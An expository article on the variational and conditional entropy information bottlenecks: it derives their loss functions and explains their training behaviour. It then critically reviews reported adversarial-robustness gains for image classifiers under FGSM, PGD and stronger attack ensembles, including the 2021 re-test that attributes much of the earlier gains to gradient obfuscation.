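VIB has an encoder whose output is partly random. For each coordinate of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the program then draws

z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise ε doesn't depend on the weights, so the program can still calculate how a change in any weight would move z, and ordinary gradient training works.

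A classifier q(y|z) then predicts the label from the code. It approximates the true probabilities p(y|z), which nobody knows. By definition,

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + average of log p(y|z)

Putting q in place of p can only lower this average. The drop equals the average KL divergence of p(y|z) from q(y|z), which is never negative. Therefore

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|z)

The last term is minus the cross-entropy. With ten equally common categories, H(Y) is 2.30 nats, so a cross-entropy of 0.30 nats means that the code contains at least 2.00 nats of information about the label. H(Y) is the same for every network, so the training objective can omit it.

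The remaining component is a code distribution r(z), shared by all inputs, which approximates p(z):

I(X;Z) = average of log [ p(z|x) / p(z) ] ≤ average of log [ p(z|x) / r(z) ]

The right-hand side is the average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)). For a single picture this divergence is the rate. The average rate overstates I(X;Z) by KL(p(z)‖r(z)), so the two agree only when r matches the actual spread of codes. Putting the two bounds together gives

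VIB loss = average of [ −log q(y|z) + β · KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) ]

Apart from the constant H(Y), this loss is never lower than the true bottleneck objective, so a low loss guarantees that the true objective is also low. The guarantee would fail if the loss penalised a lower bound on I(X;Z), because training could reduce that bound while I(X;Z) itself stayed high.

If r is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, the rate has a simple formula. Each coordinate contributes

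½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the coordinate is pure noise. It is 2 nats when μ = 2 and σ = 1, and about 1.8 nats when μ = 0 and σ = 0.1. The penalty is therefore higher for codes that lie far from the centre or are very precise.

Alemi and colleagues first tried this on MNIST digits, using a 256-coordinate code. At β = 0.001, the VIB network misclassified 1.13% of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network, a difference of 25 digits. VIB networks did best at an average rate somewhere between 10 and 100 bits, although identifying one of ten classes takes only about 3.3 bits. We can't tell from the rate alone whether these networks retained many surplus bits or the rate overstated what they retained.

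When β approached zero, the learned spreads also shrank towards zero and the network became almost noiseless. When β rose above about 0.01, the error increased sharply. The paper explains that the code then retained less than the 3.3 bits it needs to distinguish ten digits.

### From VIB to CEB

VIB penalises all the information in the code, including information about the label, which the other half of the loss rewards. CEB penalises only the residual information I(X;Z|Y). To derive it, count what the code retains about the picture and the label together, in two different orders:

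I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

The term I(Y;Z|X) is zero, because the encoder receives only the picture, and the label can't tell us anything more about the code once we know the picture. What remains is

I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z)

Computing the residual information exactly would require p(z|y), the distribution of codes within each class. Fischer approximates it with a learned distribution b(z|y), which he calls the backward encoder because it goes from the label to the code. The same argument as before gives an upper bound:

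I(X;Z|Y) ≤ average of log [ p(z|x) / b(z|y) ]

The excess is now the average of KL(p(z|y)‖b(z|y)), which is zero if each class distribution b(z|y) matches the actual distribution of z for that class. Computing the penalty requires the correct label, but the penalty is used only during training. A trained CEB network classifies new pictures without b.

If VIB's shared distribution r(z) were used instead to bound the residual information I(X;Z|Y), the average rate would equal I(X;Z) plus the mismatch between r(z) and p(z). This exceeds the residual information by that mismatch plus I(Y;Z), the information the code contains about the label. The I(Y;Z) excess remains even when r(z) matches p(z) perfectly, but a class-specific distribution avoids it.

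For example, suppose the code has a single coordinate and there are two equally common classes. The encoder gives every picture in the first class a mean of −3 and every picture in the second a mean of 3, with noise of variance 1. All pictures in a class get the same distribution of codes, so the residual information is zero. Class distributions centred at −3 and 3 give a penalty of exactly zero. The best possible shared distribution has two peaks and gives a penalty of just under 0.69 nats, roughly the one bit about the label. A standard Gaussian centred at 0 gives 4.5 nats. VIB with that Gaussian therefore pushes the two classes towards each other, where the noise makes them overlap, while CEB lets them stay apart without a penalty.

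The CEB penalty is also easier to interpret than the VIB rate because its ideal value is zero. The ideal VIB rate is I(X;Y), which has to be known in advance. It is 2.3 nats for Fashion-MNIST, but few datasets are so simple.

### The controls β and ρ

Substituting I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z) into the bottleneck objective gives

−I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z) = −(1 − β) I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z|Y)

For β below 1 we can divide by 1 − β, which doesn't change which code is best. The label term then has weight 1, and the residual information has weight β/(1 − β). Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, set β with a second number ρ, which can be anywhere on the real line:

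β = 1/(1 + e^ρ), so that β/(1 − β) = e^(−ρ)

The loss that a CEB network minimises is therefore

CEB loss = average of [ −log q(y|z) + e^(−ρ) · log ( p(z|x) / b(z|y) ) ]

Lower ρ means more compression. In Fischer's own paper, β multiplies the label term instead of the compression term, and ρ = log(β − 1). His β is the reciprocal of the one here, so a high β in his paper means weak compression. The values of ρ have the same meaning in both papers:

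| ρ | β as used here | Weight on residual information, e^(−ρ) | β in Fischer's own paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 2.72 | 1.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 149 |

Fischer expects a powerful enough network to reach the MNI point at ρ = 0 when each input determines its label. Higher values of ρ may leave surplus information in the code, and lower values may remove information about the label.

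Under the exact objective, changing ρ doesn't control the number of bits retained. In the world of four coloured shapes, every β between 0 and 1 selected the same code, the one for shape alone. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) proves more generally that if the input determines the label, varying β can't trace out the range of compromises between prediction and compression. The formula for β gives a value between 0 and 1 for every ρ, so a perfect optimiser would arrive at the MNI point whether ρ was −1 or 5.

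Real networks do compress more at lower ρ. This must come from factors outside the exact theory, such as the limited network, the Gaussian codes or imperfect optimisation. Two networks trained with the same ρ can therefore retain different amounts of information, so the amount has to be measured separately.

### A simple implementation

Fischer and Alemi turn an existing image classifier into a CEB network with very few changes:

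1. Replace the last layer with one that outputs d numbers, f(x). These are the mean of the code.
2. During training, add independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each number, so that z = f(x) + ε.
3. Feed z to an ordinary linear softmax classifier and compute the cross-entropy.
4. Learn one mean μ_y for each class, also d numbers long, as the centre of that class's code distribution.
5. Add a penalty for the distance between the picture's code and the mean of its class.

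Because both distributions are Gaussians with the same variance, the penalty for one noise draw simplifies to

½ (f(x) − μ_y) · (f(x) − μ_y + 2ε)

The noise averages out over many draws, which leaves ½ ‖f(x) − μ_y‖², half the squared distance from the picture's code to its class mean.

Suppose a two-coordinate code has f(x) = (2, 0) for a picture of a coat, and the mean for coats is (1.5, 0). The distance is 0.5, so the penalty averages ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 nats. The penalty for a single draw can differ a lot from this average. It is 0.325 nats if the noise in the first coordinate is 0.4, and −0.075 nats if the noise is −0.4. On average, the penalty adds the full 0.125 nats to the loss at ρ = 0, but only about 0.006 nats at ρ = 3, where its weight is about 0.05. In VIB with a standard Gaussian as the shared distribution, the same code would have a rate of ½ × 2² = 2 nats, because the rate would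 depend on distance from the origin rather than from the coat mean.

Training moves the class means as well as the codes. Each mean settles near the average code of its class, so the penalty then measures how widely the codes scatter within a class relative to noise of a fixed size. If the scatter is zero and the class means lie far apart, the network is at the MNI point on its training set. The penalty doesn't limit the distance between class means, and it has no term for what the weights retain about the training set.

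Fischer's earlier networks for Fashion-MNIST were more elaborate. Their codes had only four coordinates, but the encoder also learned the shape of the noise for each picture. CEB used one Gaussian per class, while VIB's shared distribution was a learned mixture of 240 Gaussians, which can fit separate clusters of codes much better than a single Gaussian at the origin.

Amjad and Geiger argue that methods like these owe their success to modifications, such as added noise and a penalty that measures distance, and not to the bottleneck principle. In their view, the penalty on mutual information effectively requires the codes of each class to form a tight cluster. A CEB network differs from an ordinary one in its noise, clustering and number of bits, so comparing the two can't show which of these made it more robust. Comparing CEB networks at different values of ρ is more informative because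 they all train with the same noise, but clustering and compression still change together.

### Removing the noise at test time

When Fischer and Alemi test a trained network, they use f(x) itself as the code and add no noise. The network then always gives the same answer for a given picture, and classifying it takes only one pass.

However, the limit on bits depended on the noise. Without noise, the deployed network is deterministic, so the results of Amjad and Geiger apply again. Its code can retain infinitely many bits for continuous inputs, and for a finite set of pictures it retains as many bits as it takes to tell apart all the pictures with different codes. In the example, a second coat with the code (2.01, 0) would be almost indistinguishable from the first during training, because the codes differ by only 0.01 and the noise has variance 1. At test time, without the noise, the two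 codes can be told apart.

The finished network still has the weights that training produced, and its codes should still cluster by class. Nothing restricts the number of bits any more, so any extra robustness over an ordinary network has to come from this learned arrangement of codes. The network is therefore formally compressed only during training, not when an attacker faces it.

Other experiments have kept the noise. Alemi and colleagues evaluated their digit classifier with one random code per picture, and again with the average prediction over twelve codes. Averaging helped at intermediate values of β.

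### The consistent classifier and the tightness of the bounds

A CEB network describes the classes in two ways, through a linear classifier that divides the space of codes into regions and through a set of class distributions b(z|y). The two descriptions can be inconsistent. For example, the classifier might assign a code to "coat" even though the code lies closer to the mean for "pullover".

The consistent classifier removes this possibility by calculating the label probabilities from the class distributions with Bayes' rule:

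q(y|z) = b(z|y) p(y) / Σ b(z|y′) p(y′)

where the sum runs over all classes y′, and p(y) is how common each class is. With equally common classes and Gaussians of variance 1, the most probable class is simply the one with the nearest mean. If coats have the mean (1.5, 0) and the only other class has the mean (−1.5, 0), a code at (2, 0) has squared distances of 0.25 and 12.25. Half the difference is 6, so the probability of "coat" is 1/(1 + e^(−6)), or 99.75%. The network no longer needs separate weights for its classifier.

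On ImageNet, Fischer and Alemi found that this change improved accuracy slightly. Their largest network misclassified 20.7% of the test photographs after ordinary training, 19.3% with CEB, and 19.1% with CEB and the consistent classifier.

Fischer trained his CIFAR-10 networks with a variant called CatGen, which matches each code to the correct label among those of the K examples in the current training batch, rather than among all the classes. Its estimate of how much information the code carries about the label cannot exceed log K nats. Fischer's batches had 250 examples, so the limit was 5.5 nats, well above the 2.3 needed to distinguish ten classes. He then tested these networks with the consistent classifier.

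The consistent classifier also helps explain why CEB tends to do better than VIB. Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as a tighter approximation to the information bottleneck, which is true for the residual information alone. Once the label term is included, either method can be tighter. *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional* (Geiger and Fischer, 2020) derives the exact errors. VIB's error is the mismatch between r(z) and p(z), plus the classifier's error weighted by 1 + e^ρ. CEB's error is the mismatch between b(z|y) and the true class distributions, plus the classifier's error weighted by only e^ρ. CEB is therefore tighter if the classifier is the main source of error, and VIB can be tighter if b(z|y) fits the class distributions badly.

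Geiger and Fischer also prove that when CEB must use the consistent classifier and VIB may choose any shared distribution that the class distributions could form, the best VIB bound is at least as tight as the best CEB bound. Yet the consistent version of CEB was the more accurate one on ImageNet. They conclude that CEB's advantage doesn't come from approximating the bottleneck more closely, and suggest that the CEB loss may produce useful properties in the code whatever its relation to the bottleneck.

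Fischer's measurements on Fashion-MNIST support the same conclusion. He estimated how much information his networks retained using a separate lower bound on I(X;Z), computed by comparing each code with the average code distribution of its training batch. At each ρ, the CEB and VIB networks had nearly the same estimate, about 2.3 nats at ρ = 0, but the CEB networks were more accurate and more robust. If the estimates are close to the true values, the amount of information retained can't explain the difference between the two methods.

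### Collapse during training

Strong compression can make a network learn nothing. If the encoder gives every picture the same code, the penalty is zero but the network can only guess, so its cross-entropy with ten classes is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. In the exact theory, the MNI code always has a lower loss than this when the input determines the label, because its residual information and cross-entropy are both zero. But the network has to find that code, and early in training its codes contain little information about the label while their scatter already incurs a penalty.

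Fischer and Alemi trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10, with ρ going from −1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Only the 17 networks with ρ of at least 1 learned the task, and the other eight performed at chance. They report the same failure on every dataset when the network is too small for the chosen ρ, and that only a larger network makes training at low ρ possible. Fischer's separate CIFAR-10 experiments agree, since a deeper network trained successfully at ρ = 0. A small network may be unable to give all the images of a class nearly the same code, so it can't avoid the penalty without also losing information about the labels.

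To avoid an early collapse, training can start with almost no compression and add it gradually, which is known as annealing. This lets the network learn codes that separate the classes before it compresses them.

Even when a network does learn, the strongest compression isn't always the best. On ImageNet, the ρ that gave the best ordinary accuracy ranged from 2 for the largest network to 6 for one of the smaller ones, so the weight on the residual information was between 0.14 and 0.0025. This is much weaker compression than at ρ = 0, which Fischer associates with the MNI point. Fischer and Alemi note that the best ρ tends to approach 0 as networks grow.

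The point of collapse also depends on the code distributions. The VIB digit classifier of Alemi and colleagues failed once β rose above about 0.01 (ρ below about 4.6). Fischer's VIB networks for Fashion-MNIST still learned at far lower ρ, although their accuracy suffered. The experiments differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that a single Gaussian at the origin heavily penalizes codes that form ten separate clusters, while a mixture of 240 Gaussians does not.

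### Other ways to estimate the information

Many later methods keep the VIB loss unchanged. For example, *Hyper-VIB* (2025), which is about sending task-relevant data over a communication channel, still adds Gaussian noise to the code and uses a standard Gaussian as the shared distribution.

Information Dropout, by Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto, multiplies the network's activations by random noise instead of adding noise to them. Amjad and Geiger describe minimising its version of the bottleneck, with an extra term that encourages the coordinates of the code to be independent, as equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy training with this multiplicative noise. The nonlinear information bottleneck of Artemy Kolchinsky and colleagues also uses a noisy code, but does not assume that the codes follow a particular shared distribution. It computes a bound on I(X;Z) from the codes themselves,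 and the codes it learns also form dense clusters. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Learning CIFAR-10 with a Simple Entropy Estimator Using Information Bottleneck Objectives*, likewise train with a direct estimate of entropy and report competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Another group of methods changes the label term. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) keeps VIB's rate and cross-entropy terms but subtracts the average entropy of the classifier's predictions, capped at H(Y). The new bound is tighter than the VIB loss that omits the constant H(Y), but not tighter than the one that includes it. The subtracted entropy lowers the loss when predictions are less certain, so the method affects the network's confidence as well as its code.

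*Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) replaces the label term with a classification task. The method trains a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish genuine pairs of codes and labels from pairs whose labels have been shuffled. Half the pairs are of each kind. If the code contains no information about the label, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and its cross-entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The further its cross-entropy falls below that, the more information the code must contain about the label. A formula derived in the paper converts the difference into a guaranteed minimum for I(Z;Y).

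A guaranteed minimum is suitable for a quantity that training should increase, but the penalty on I(X;Z) needs a guaranteed maximum. This method therefore improves the part of the bottleneck that rewards prediction, but compression still requires another method. Dorent and colleagues tested it as a bottleneck only on MNIST, where it classified 98.8% of the test digits correctly, compared with 97.6% for VIB in the same set-up. Alemi and colleagues had reached 98.9% with VIB on the same digits nine years earlier, so at least part of the gap is probably due to the network and settings used for VIB.

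## Adversarial examples: the reported gains and the stronger tests

Some of the most striking early results for bottleneck training were against adversarial attacks. Between 2016 and 2020, VIB and CEB networks resisted attacks that almost always fooled ordinary networks, and some CEB networks appeared more robust than a network trained on adversarial examples. In 2021, a group that included one of the inventors of VIB ran similar tests with stronger attacks, and most of the advantage disappeared. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it, so the details of each attack matter as much as the score.

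### VIB on digits and photographs

Alemi and colleagues attacked their MNIST classifiers with FGSM and with an optimisation attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches over many steps for the smallest change, measured in L2, that produces a wrong label, whereas FGSM limits the change to a fixed size. At the time, no published attack found smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's. The random noise in a VIB network's code would make the attacker's gradient noisy, so Alemi and colleagues averaged the predictions over twelve random codes.

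On the first 1,000 test digits, FGSM cut the ordinary network's accuracy to about 5% with a budget of 0.35 and to about 1% with a budget of 0.5. The VIB networks did better, and their advantage grew with β. The Carlini–Wagner attack cut accuracy to 0% for both the ordinary network and one trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. VIB networks kept a significant share of their accuracy over a broad range of β.

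But the VIB networks resisted the Carlini–Wagner attack surprisingly well even when β was so close to zero that the information penalty had practically no effect. Alemi and colleagues explain this by the network's architecture. A Gaussian code followed by a softmax classifier behaves roughly like a quadratic function, and earlier theoretical work had found that quadratic classifiers can be more robust than linear ones. So at least part of the advantage seems to have come from the architecture rather than from compression.

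For ImageNet, they trained a small VIB classifier on the 1,536 numbers that the second-to-last layer of a pretrained network, Inception ResNet V2, produces for each photograph. At β = 0.01, this classifier labelled 80.1% of the test photographs correctly with a rate of about 45 bits. The same classifier without a bottleneck reached 78.8%. They then chose 30 photographs that the VIB network classified correctly and used the Carlini–Wagner attack to try to make the networks label each one "soccer ball". The attack always succeeded against the classifier without a bottleneck and against the original Inception network, but it failed against VIB on 13 of the 30 photographs (43%).

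The attack changed the label of all 30 photographs, including the 13 counted as failures, where the VIB network gave a different wrong answer from the one the attacker wanted. Any classifier will eventually give a wrong answer if the attacker can change the picture without limit, so the size of the changes is better evidence of robustness than the number of failures. The average L2 change was 43.3 for the VIB network, 14.4 for the original Inception network and 6.5 for the ordinary classifier. People could often see the changes made against VIB, whereas the others were hardly noticeable. The networks do differ under this attack, but it may have missed smaller changes that would also have fooled the VIB network.

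### CEB on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10

Fischer ran a more systematic experiment on Fashion-MNIST. He trained 60 networks with the same encoder design and training settings: four ordinary networks, plus four VIB and four CEB networks at each of seven values of ρ from −1 to 5. None was trained on adversarial examples. He then used PGD, once with an L2 budget and once with an L∞ budget, to push each picture towards the category "trouser". He chose trousers because they are the most distinctive category, whereas with shirts the ordinary difficulty of telling one kind from another would have affected the result.

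Robustness to both attacks rose as ρ fell. Against them, CEB was more robust than VIB at every ρ, and more robust than the ordinary network at every ρ except 5, where compression was weakest. Lowering ρ from 0 to −1 increased robustness slightly but reduced accuracy a lot. Fischer also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which succeeded every time against the ordinary network, 55.2% of the time against VIB at ρ = 4, and 35.8% of the time against both VIB and CEB at ρ = 0.

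A steady trend across otherwise similar networks is better evidence for the hypothesis than a single comparison. However, Fischer counted a PGD attack as successful only if it changed a correctly labelled picture to "trouser", so an attack that turned a coat into a pullover counted as a failure. An attacker who accepts any mistake has an easier task. Stronger compression may also have made the gradients less useful to the attacker, in which case PGD would fail more often at low ρ even if the networks were no more robust.

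For CIFAR-10, Fischer trained much larger networks, three at ρ = 0 and three at ρ = 5, and kept the most accurate of each. The ρ = 0 network correctly classified 97.5% of the unaltered test pictures, about ten points more than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. He attacked it with seven steps of PGD at many budgets. The CEB network was more robust than the adversarially trained one at every L2 budget and at every L∞ budget outside the range from 2 to 7 (on the scale of 0 to 255), including 8, the budget that Mądry and colleagues had used in training.

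Fischer's network seemed to gain more robustness without the drawbacks of adversarial training, which would be remarkable if CEB were the cause. But the network was also larger than its rival and used AutoAugment, which automatically alters pictures to make the training data more varied. Fischer didn't compare it with an ordinary network of the same size and training, so we can't tell how much of the robustness came from CEB.

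Fischer and Alemi filled that gap by using the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues and training an ordinary network alongside the CEB networks. The ordinary network and the CEB networks that learned the task each classified between 93.9% and 95.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. Under twenty steps of PGD with an L∞ budget, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 8%. The CEB networks did much better, their robustness increased as ρ fell, and many beat the adversarially trained network. Under an L2 attack, the CEB networks stayed above 80%, while the ordinary network scored 66% and the adversarially trained one 45.7%. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to an attack it hadn't been trained on.

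Fischer and Alemi's results depended heavily on removing batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers inside a network during training and has nothing to do with bottlenecks. When they left it in, CEB networks of this design rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the L∞ attack, although lower ρ still gave higher robustness. An ordinary network with batch normalisation scored 0%.

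Their attack also took small steps. Each step was 4/3 of the budget divided by the number of steps, so with a budget of 8 and twenty steps, each step could change a colour value by only about 0.53. All twenty together could move it by 10.7, although the permitted range, from −8 to +8, is 16 wide. This left the attack few chances to recover if its first steps went in a bad direction.

### CEB on ImageNet

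Fischer and Alemi trained 86 networks on ImageNet and attacked them with PGD, choosing a random wrong label as the target for each photograph. In their February 2020 preprint, they report that training ResNet-152 with CEB at ρ = 2, without AutoAugment, raised its accuracy under attack from 0.09% to 17.09%. It still misclassified more than four in five of the altered photographs. The smaller ResNet-50 gained almost nothing, scoring about 0.6% under both the L2 and the L∞ attack when trained without AutoAugment at ρ = 4.

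Fischer and Alemi changed the attacks for the journal version, published in September 2020, and no longer gave the headline figure of 17.09%. They now reported that ResNet-50's score rose from 0.3% to 19.8% under a redesigned L2 attack. ResNet-152 at ρ = 3 scored 16.2% under the L∞ attack and 29.1% under the new L2 attack, while the ordinary network scored 0.6% under each.

The L∞ results for ResNet-50 are the most informative, because the preprint and the journal version describe almost the same test. Both give a budget of 16, a step size of 2, ρ = 4 and the same accuracy on unaltered photographs. Accuracy under attack was 0.6% in the preprint, which used twenty steps, and 9.0% in the journal version, which used ten. If nothing else changed, halving the number of steps raised the measured accuracy fifteenfold. ResNet-152 held up better, scoring about 16% in both versions, but only against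 this type of attack.

### How gradients can mislead an attacker

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss, so they work well when the loss rises fairly smoothly towards the nearest mistake. If the loss surface is flat or jagged around a picture, the gradient may not give a useful direction, and the attack can fail even though a small change to the picture would fool the model. This is called gradient obfuscation or gradient masking.

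Very high confidence is one possible cause. The attacker wants to raise the cross-entropy loss, but this loss hardly changes when the network is almost certain. Suppose the score of the correct class is 110 points above all the others. The softmax function then gives each wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to zero in single-precision arithmetic. The calculated gradient is also exactly zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow. This doesn't make the network robust, since the attacker can still get a usable gradient by using the difference between the scores instead of the probabilities. CEB allows such large differences because its penalty doesn't limit the distance between class means.

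Fischer knew about the problem and tested for it with transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the harmful changes on one network and uses them against another. Obfuscation in the target network can't interfere, because the attacker never uses its gradients. If a network only looks robust because its gradients are misleading, transfer attacks should do more damage than direct ones. Fischer made adversarial pictures with his CEB network at ρ = 5 and with the network of Mądry and colleagues, and found that they did less damage to his CEB network at ρ = 0 than the direct attack did. He concluded that his models were not masking their gradients.

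The test is a reasonable way to detect obfuscation, but it can't rule it out. A transfer attack may fail because the two networks have different weaknesses. Fischer's two source networks were also poor choices. The one at ρ = 5 was a CEB network, so its gradients may also have been obfuscated, which would make PGD's adversarial pictures weak. The other was adversarially trained, so the pictures that fool it may exploit different features from those that fool a network without adversarial training. An ordinary network would have been an obvious third source. Even if the direct attack does more damage than the transferred ones, a better direct attack could do more still.

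### The 2021 re-test

Korshunova and colleagues tested VIB and CEB directly for gradient obfuscation. They trained new networks instead of attacking the original ones, with ten networks at each setting, each starting from different random weights, to see how much the results varied. One of the five authors, Alexander Alemi, was also the first author of the VIB paper and Fischer's co-author on the CEB robustness paper.

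They began by repeating the MNIST experiment of Alemi and colleagues with the same kind of VIB network, and again found that VIB networks were much more accurate than ordinary ones under FGSM. The best β was now 0.01 instead of 0.1. Unlike Alemi and colleagues, they also found that the results depended on whether the network used its noise during the test.

The score at a budget of 0.5 was suspicious, however. At that budget, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so a classifier must give them all the same answer and, with ten classes, will be right about 10% of the time. This attack requires no gradients or knowledge of the network. Robust accuracy well above 10% at this budget therefore means that the attack used was weaker than the grey square. The VIB networks scored above 10% under FGSM, so following their gradients did not produce the strongest adversarial examples.

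Next, they attacked the VIB networks trained at β = 0.01 with forty steps of PGD at a smaller budget of 0.2, and repeated the attack from an increasing number of random starting points. A picture counts as robust only if every restart fails. Extra restarts should make little difference on a smooth loss surface, where most starting points lead to similar results, but on a jagged one each restart is more like a new chance to fool the network. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of fooling the network on a given picture, 90% of such pictures survive one attempt, 12% survive twenty, and only 0.5% survive fifty.

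With enough restarts, the robust accuracy of the VIB networks fell to zero. They had looked robust because the attack had stopped too soon. With restarts at a budget of 0.1, VIB networks could even be less robust than the ordinary network.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-18 network with a few extra layers. Korshunova and colleagues first applied the standard twenty-step PGD attack with one starting point. Some of their ordinary networks scored higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. These networks had no defence, and the experimenters had deliberately let them overfit, so they were very unlikely to be that robust. Running the attack from more starting points also sharply lowered the accuracy of the CEB networks.

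To get a more reliable figure, they combined several stronger attacks and counted a picture as robust only if it survived them all:

- AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, raising the cross-entropy loss. It ran for 100 steps from each of five starting points.
- AutoPGD again with the same number of steps and starting points, but using a loss based on differences between the class scores, which still gives a useful gradient when the network is extremely confident.
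- MultiTargeted, which aims at particular wrong classes instead of any mistake. It ran for 200 steps from each of ten starting points.

That allows about 3,000 steps in total for each picture, compared with twenty in the standard attack. The ordinary networks all scored zero. The CEB networks' scores varied widely with their random starting weights, and the best network, trained at ρ = 2, classified 15.8% of the attacked pictures correctly. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was above 90%. These figures exclude networks that collapsed to guessing during training, which happened mainly at ρ = 1.

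The experimenters also plotted how the loss of the best CEB network changed around individual test pictures. The surfaces had large flat areas, unlike the smooth slopes typical of adversarially trained networks. This explains why attacks on the cross-entropy loss worked so poorly. The plots suggested that the network might be robust to changes much smaller than the usual budget of 8, which would be a real benefit but far smaller than the one reported in the earlier experiments.

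Korshunova and colleagues concluded that "information bottlenecks alone are not a strong defense strategy" and that obfuscation had probably influenced the earlier results. They called their experiments "inconclusive" on whether VIB and CEB networks are any more robust than undefended ones. On MNIST, the promising early results under FGSM did not hold under PGD with restarts. On CIFAR-10, some CEB networks were significantly more robust than undefended ones even under the strongest attack, but nobody knew why others trained in the same way were not. The random starting weights or unstable training may have contributed. Part of the variation could also come from the attack, which may have missed adversarial examples on some networks, so the 15.8% is also an upper limit.

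The re-test removes the main reason for believing the original figures for the CEB networks, because an undefended network also passed the test that they had passed. It did not measure the robustness of those earlier networks, which were larger, trained on more heavily altered pictures and, in the case of Fischer and Alemi, built without batch normalisation. Some of them might have scored above 15.8% under the same attacks.

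It also casts doubt on the L2 comparison. The ordinary network scored 66% and the adversarially trained one 45.7%, which Fischer and Alemi took as a failure of adversarial training. They had set the strength of the L2 attack so that it was about as hard for the adversarially trained network as the L∞ attack. An attack tuned this way may work well on that network's smooth loss surface but badly on the ordinary network's. The ordinary network had no defence, so its high score is better read as a sign that the attack was too weak.

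### Later claims for bottlenecks alone

Several groups have since reported that new kinds of bottleneck resist attacks without adversarial training. Most of the attacks they used are closer to the 2020 attacks than to those in the re-test.

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, cite the re-test as a reason to improve VIB. They argue that VIB mixes up robust features, such as the shape of a dog, with non-robust ones, such as the grass behind it. Their method adds noise to the network's internal features and penalises the network if the noise's effect on its prediction differs between draws. They aim to keep a picture's content and reduce the influence of its style.

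Their results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST include plain VIB and adversarial training, with all figures in per cent:

| Training method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, 20-step PGD | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| VIB | 66.1 | 41.8 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| Causal bottleneck | 81.1 | 53.7 | 50.8 | 14.1 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 78.3 | 69.8 | 56.4 | 41.9 |

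Under FGSM, the causal bottleneck is about as accurate as adversarial training. Under PGD it is well behind, and on Fashion-MNIST it loses almost three quarters of its FGSM accuracy, while VIB drops from 25.9% to 4.0%. In the re-test, restarting the attack reduced VIB's apparently good score to zero, so the PGD figures for both bottleneck methods could fall further with more restarts. The bottleneck methods kept more of their accuracy on unaltered images. VIB classified 98.7% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly, compared with 93.9% for adversarial training.

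Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, mainly studied training sets with wrong labels. Their method splits the representation into one part for correct labels and another for mistaken ones. They also attacked their CIFAR-10 networks, but the comparison in the main text uses only FGSM. At a budget of 0.2, their method scored 49.6% and plain VIB scored 36.6%.

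These scores are surprisingly high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.2 equals 51 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. Adversarially trained networks typically get around 60% under FGSM at that usual budget, and it would be strange for a VIB network without such training to come close at six times the budget. The scores are probably high because FGSM takes one big step along the gradient, which often overshoots or points the wrong way. The experiment may well show that the new method copes with wrong labels better than VIB, which was its purpose, but it provides little evidence about robustness to a determined attacker.

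In *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained spiking neural networks with a loss that is essentially CEB. The units in these networks communicate through brief pulses to save energy. They report that on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, their network scored 26.7% under PGD, while the same network without a bottleneck scored 0.02%. With a budget of 4, the scores were 47.6% and 0.8%. The bottleneck lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.9% to 89.7%.

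The difference is large, and the ordinary spiking network shows that the attack can work on this type of network. But the attack had only seven steps, and Zha and colleagues report no restarts and no results with stronger collections of attacks. Spiking networks are also harder to attack because a unit either fires or doesn't, so a small change to its input usually doesn't change its output and the true gradient is zero. The attacker has to replace this jump with a smooth curve and follow an approximate gradient. A bottleneck could make that approximation worse without making the network more robust.

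The result also depended on the number of time steps over which the spiking network processed each picture. When Zha and colleagues increased these from four to eight, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8 fell from 26.7% to 16.1%. They describe the robustness as a side effect of their training method, and say it doesn't show that the method is better than adversarial training.

These experiments don't contradict the re-test, because none of the comparisons described here used an attack of similar strength. They do suggest that networks with bottlenecks are harder to fool quickly, which Korshunova and colleagues had already found for VIB and CEB. That may have some value against a careless attacker.

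### Bottlenecks combined with adversarial training

Korshunova and colleagues suggested combining bottlenecks with adversarial training. Methods that combine the two score much higher under strong attacks, but most of the robustness comes from the adversarial training.

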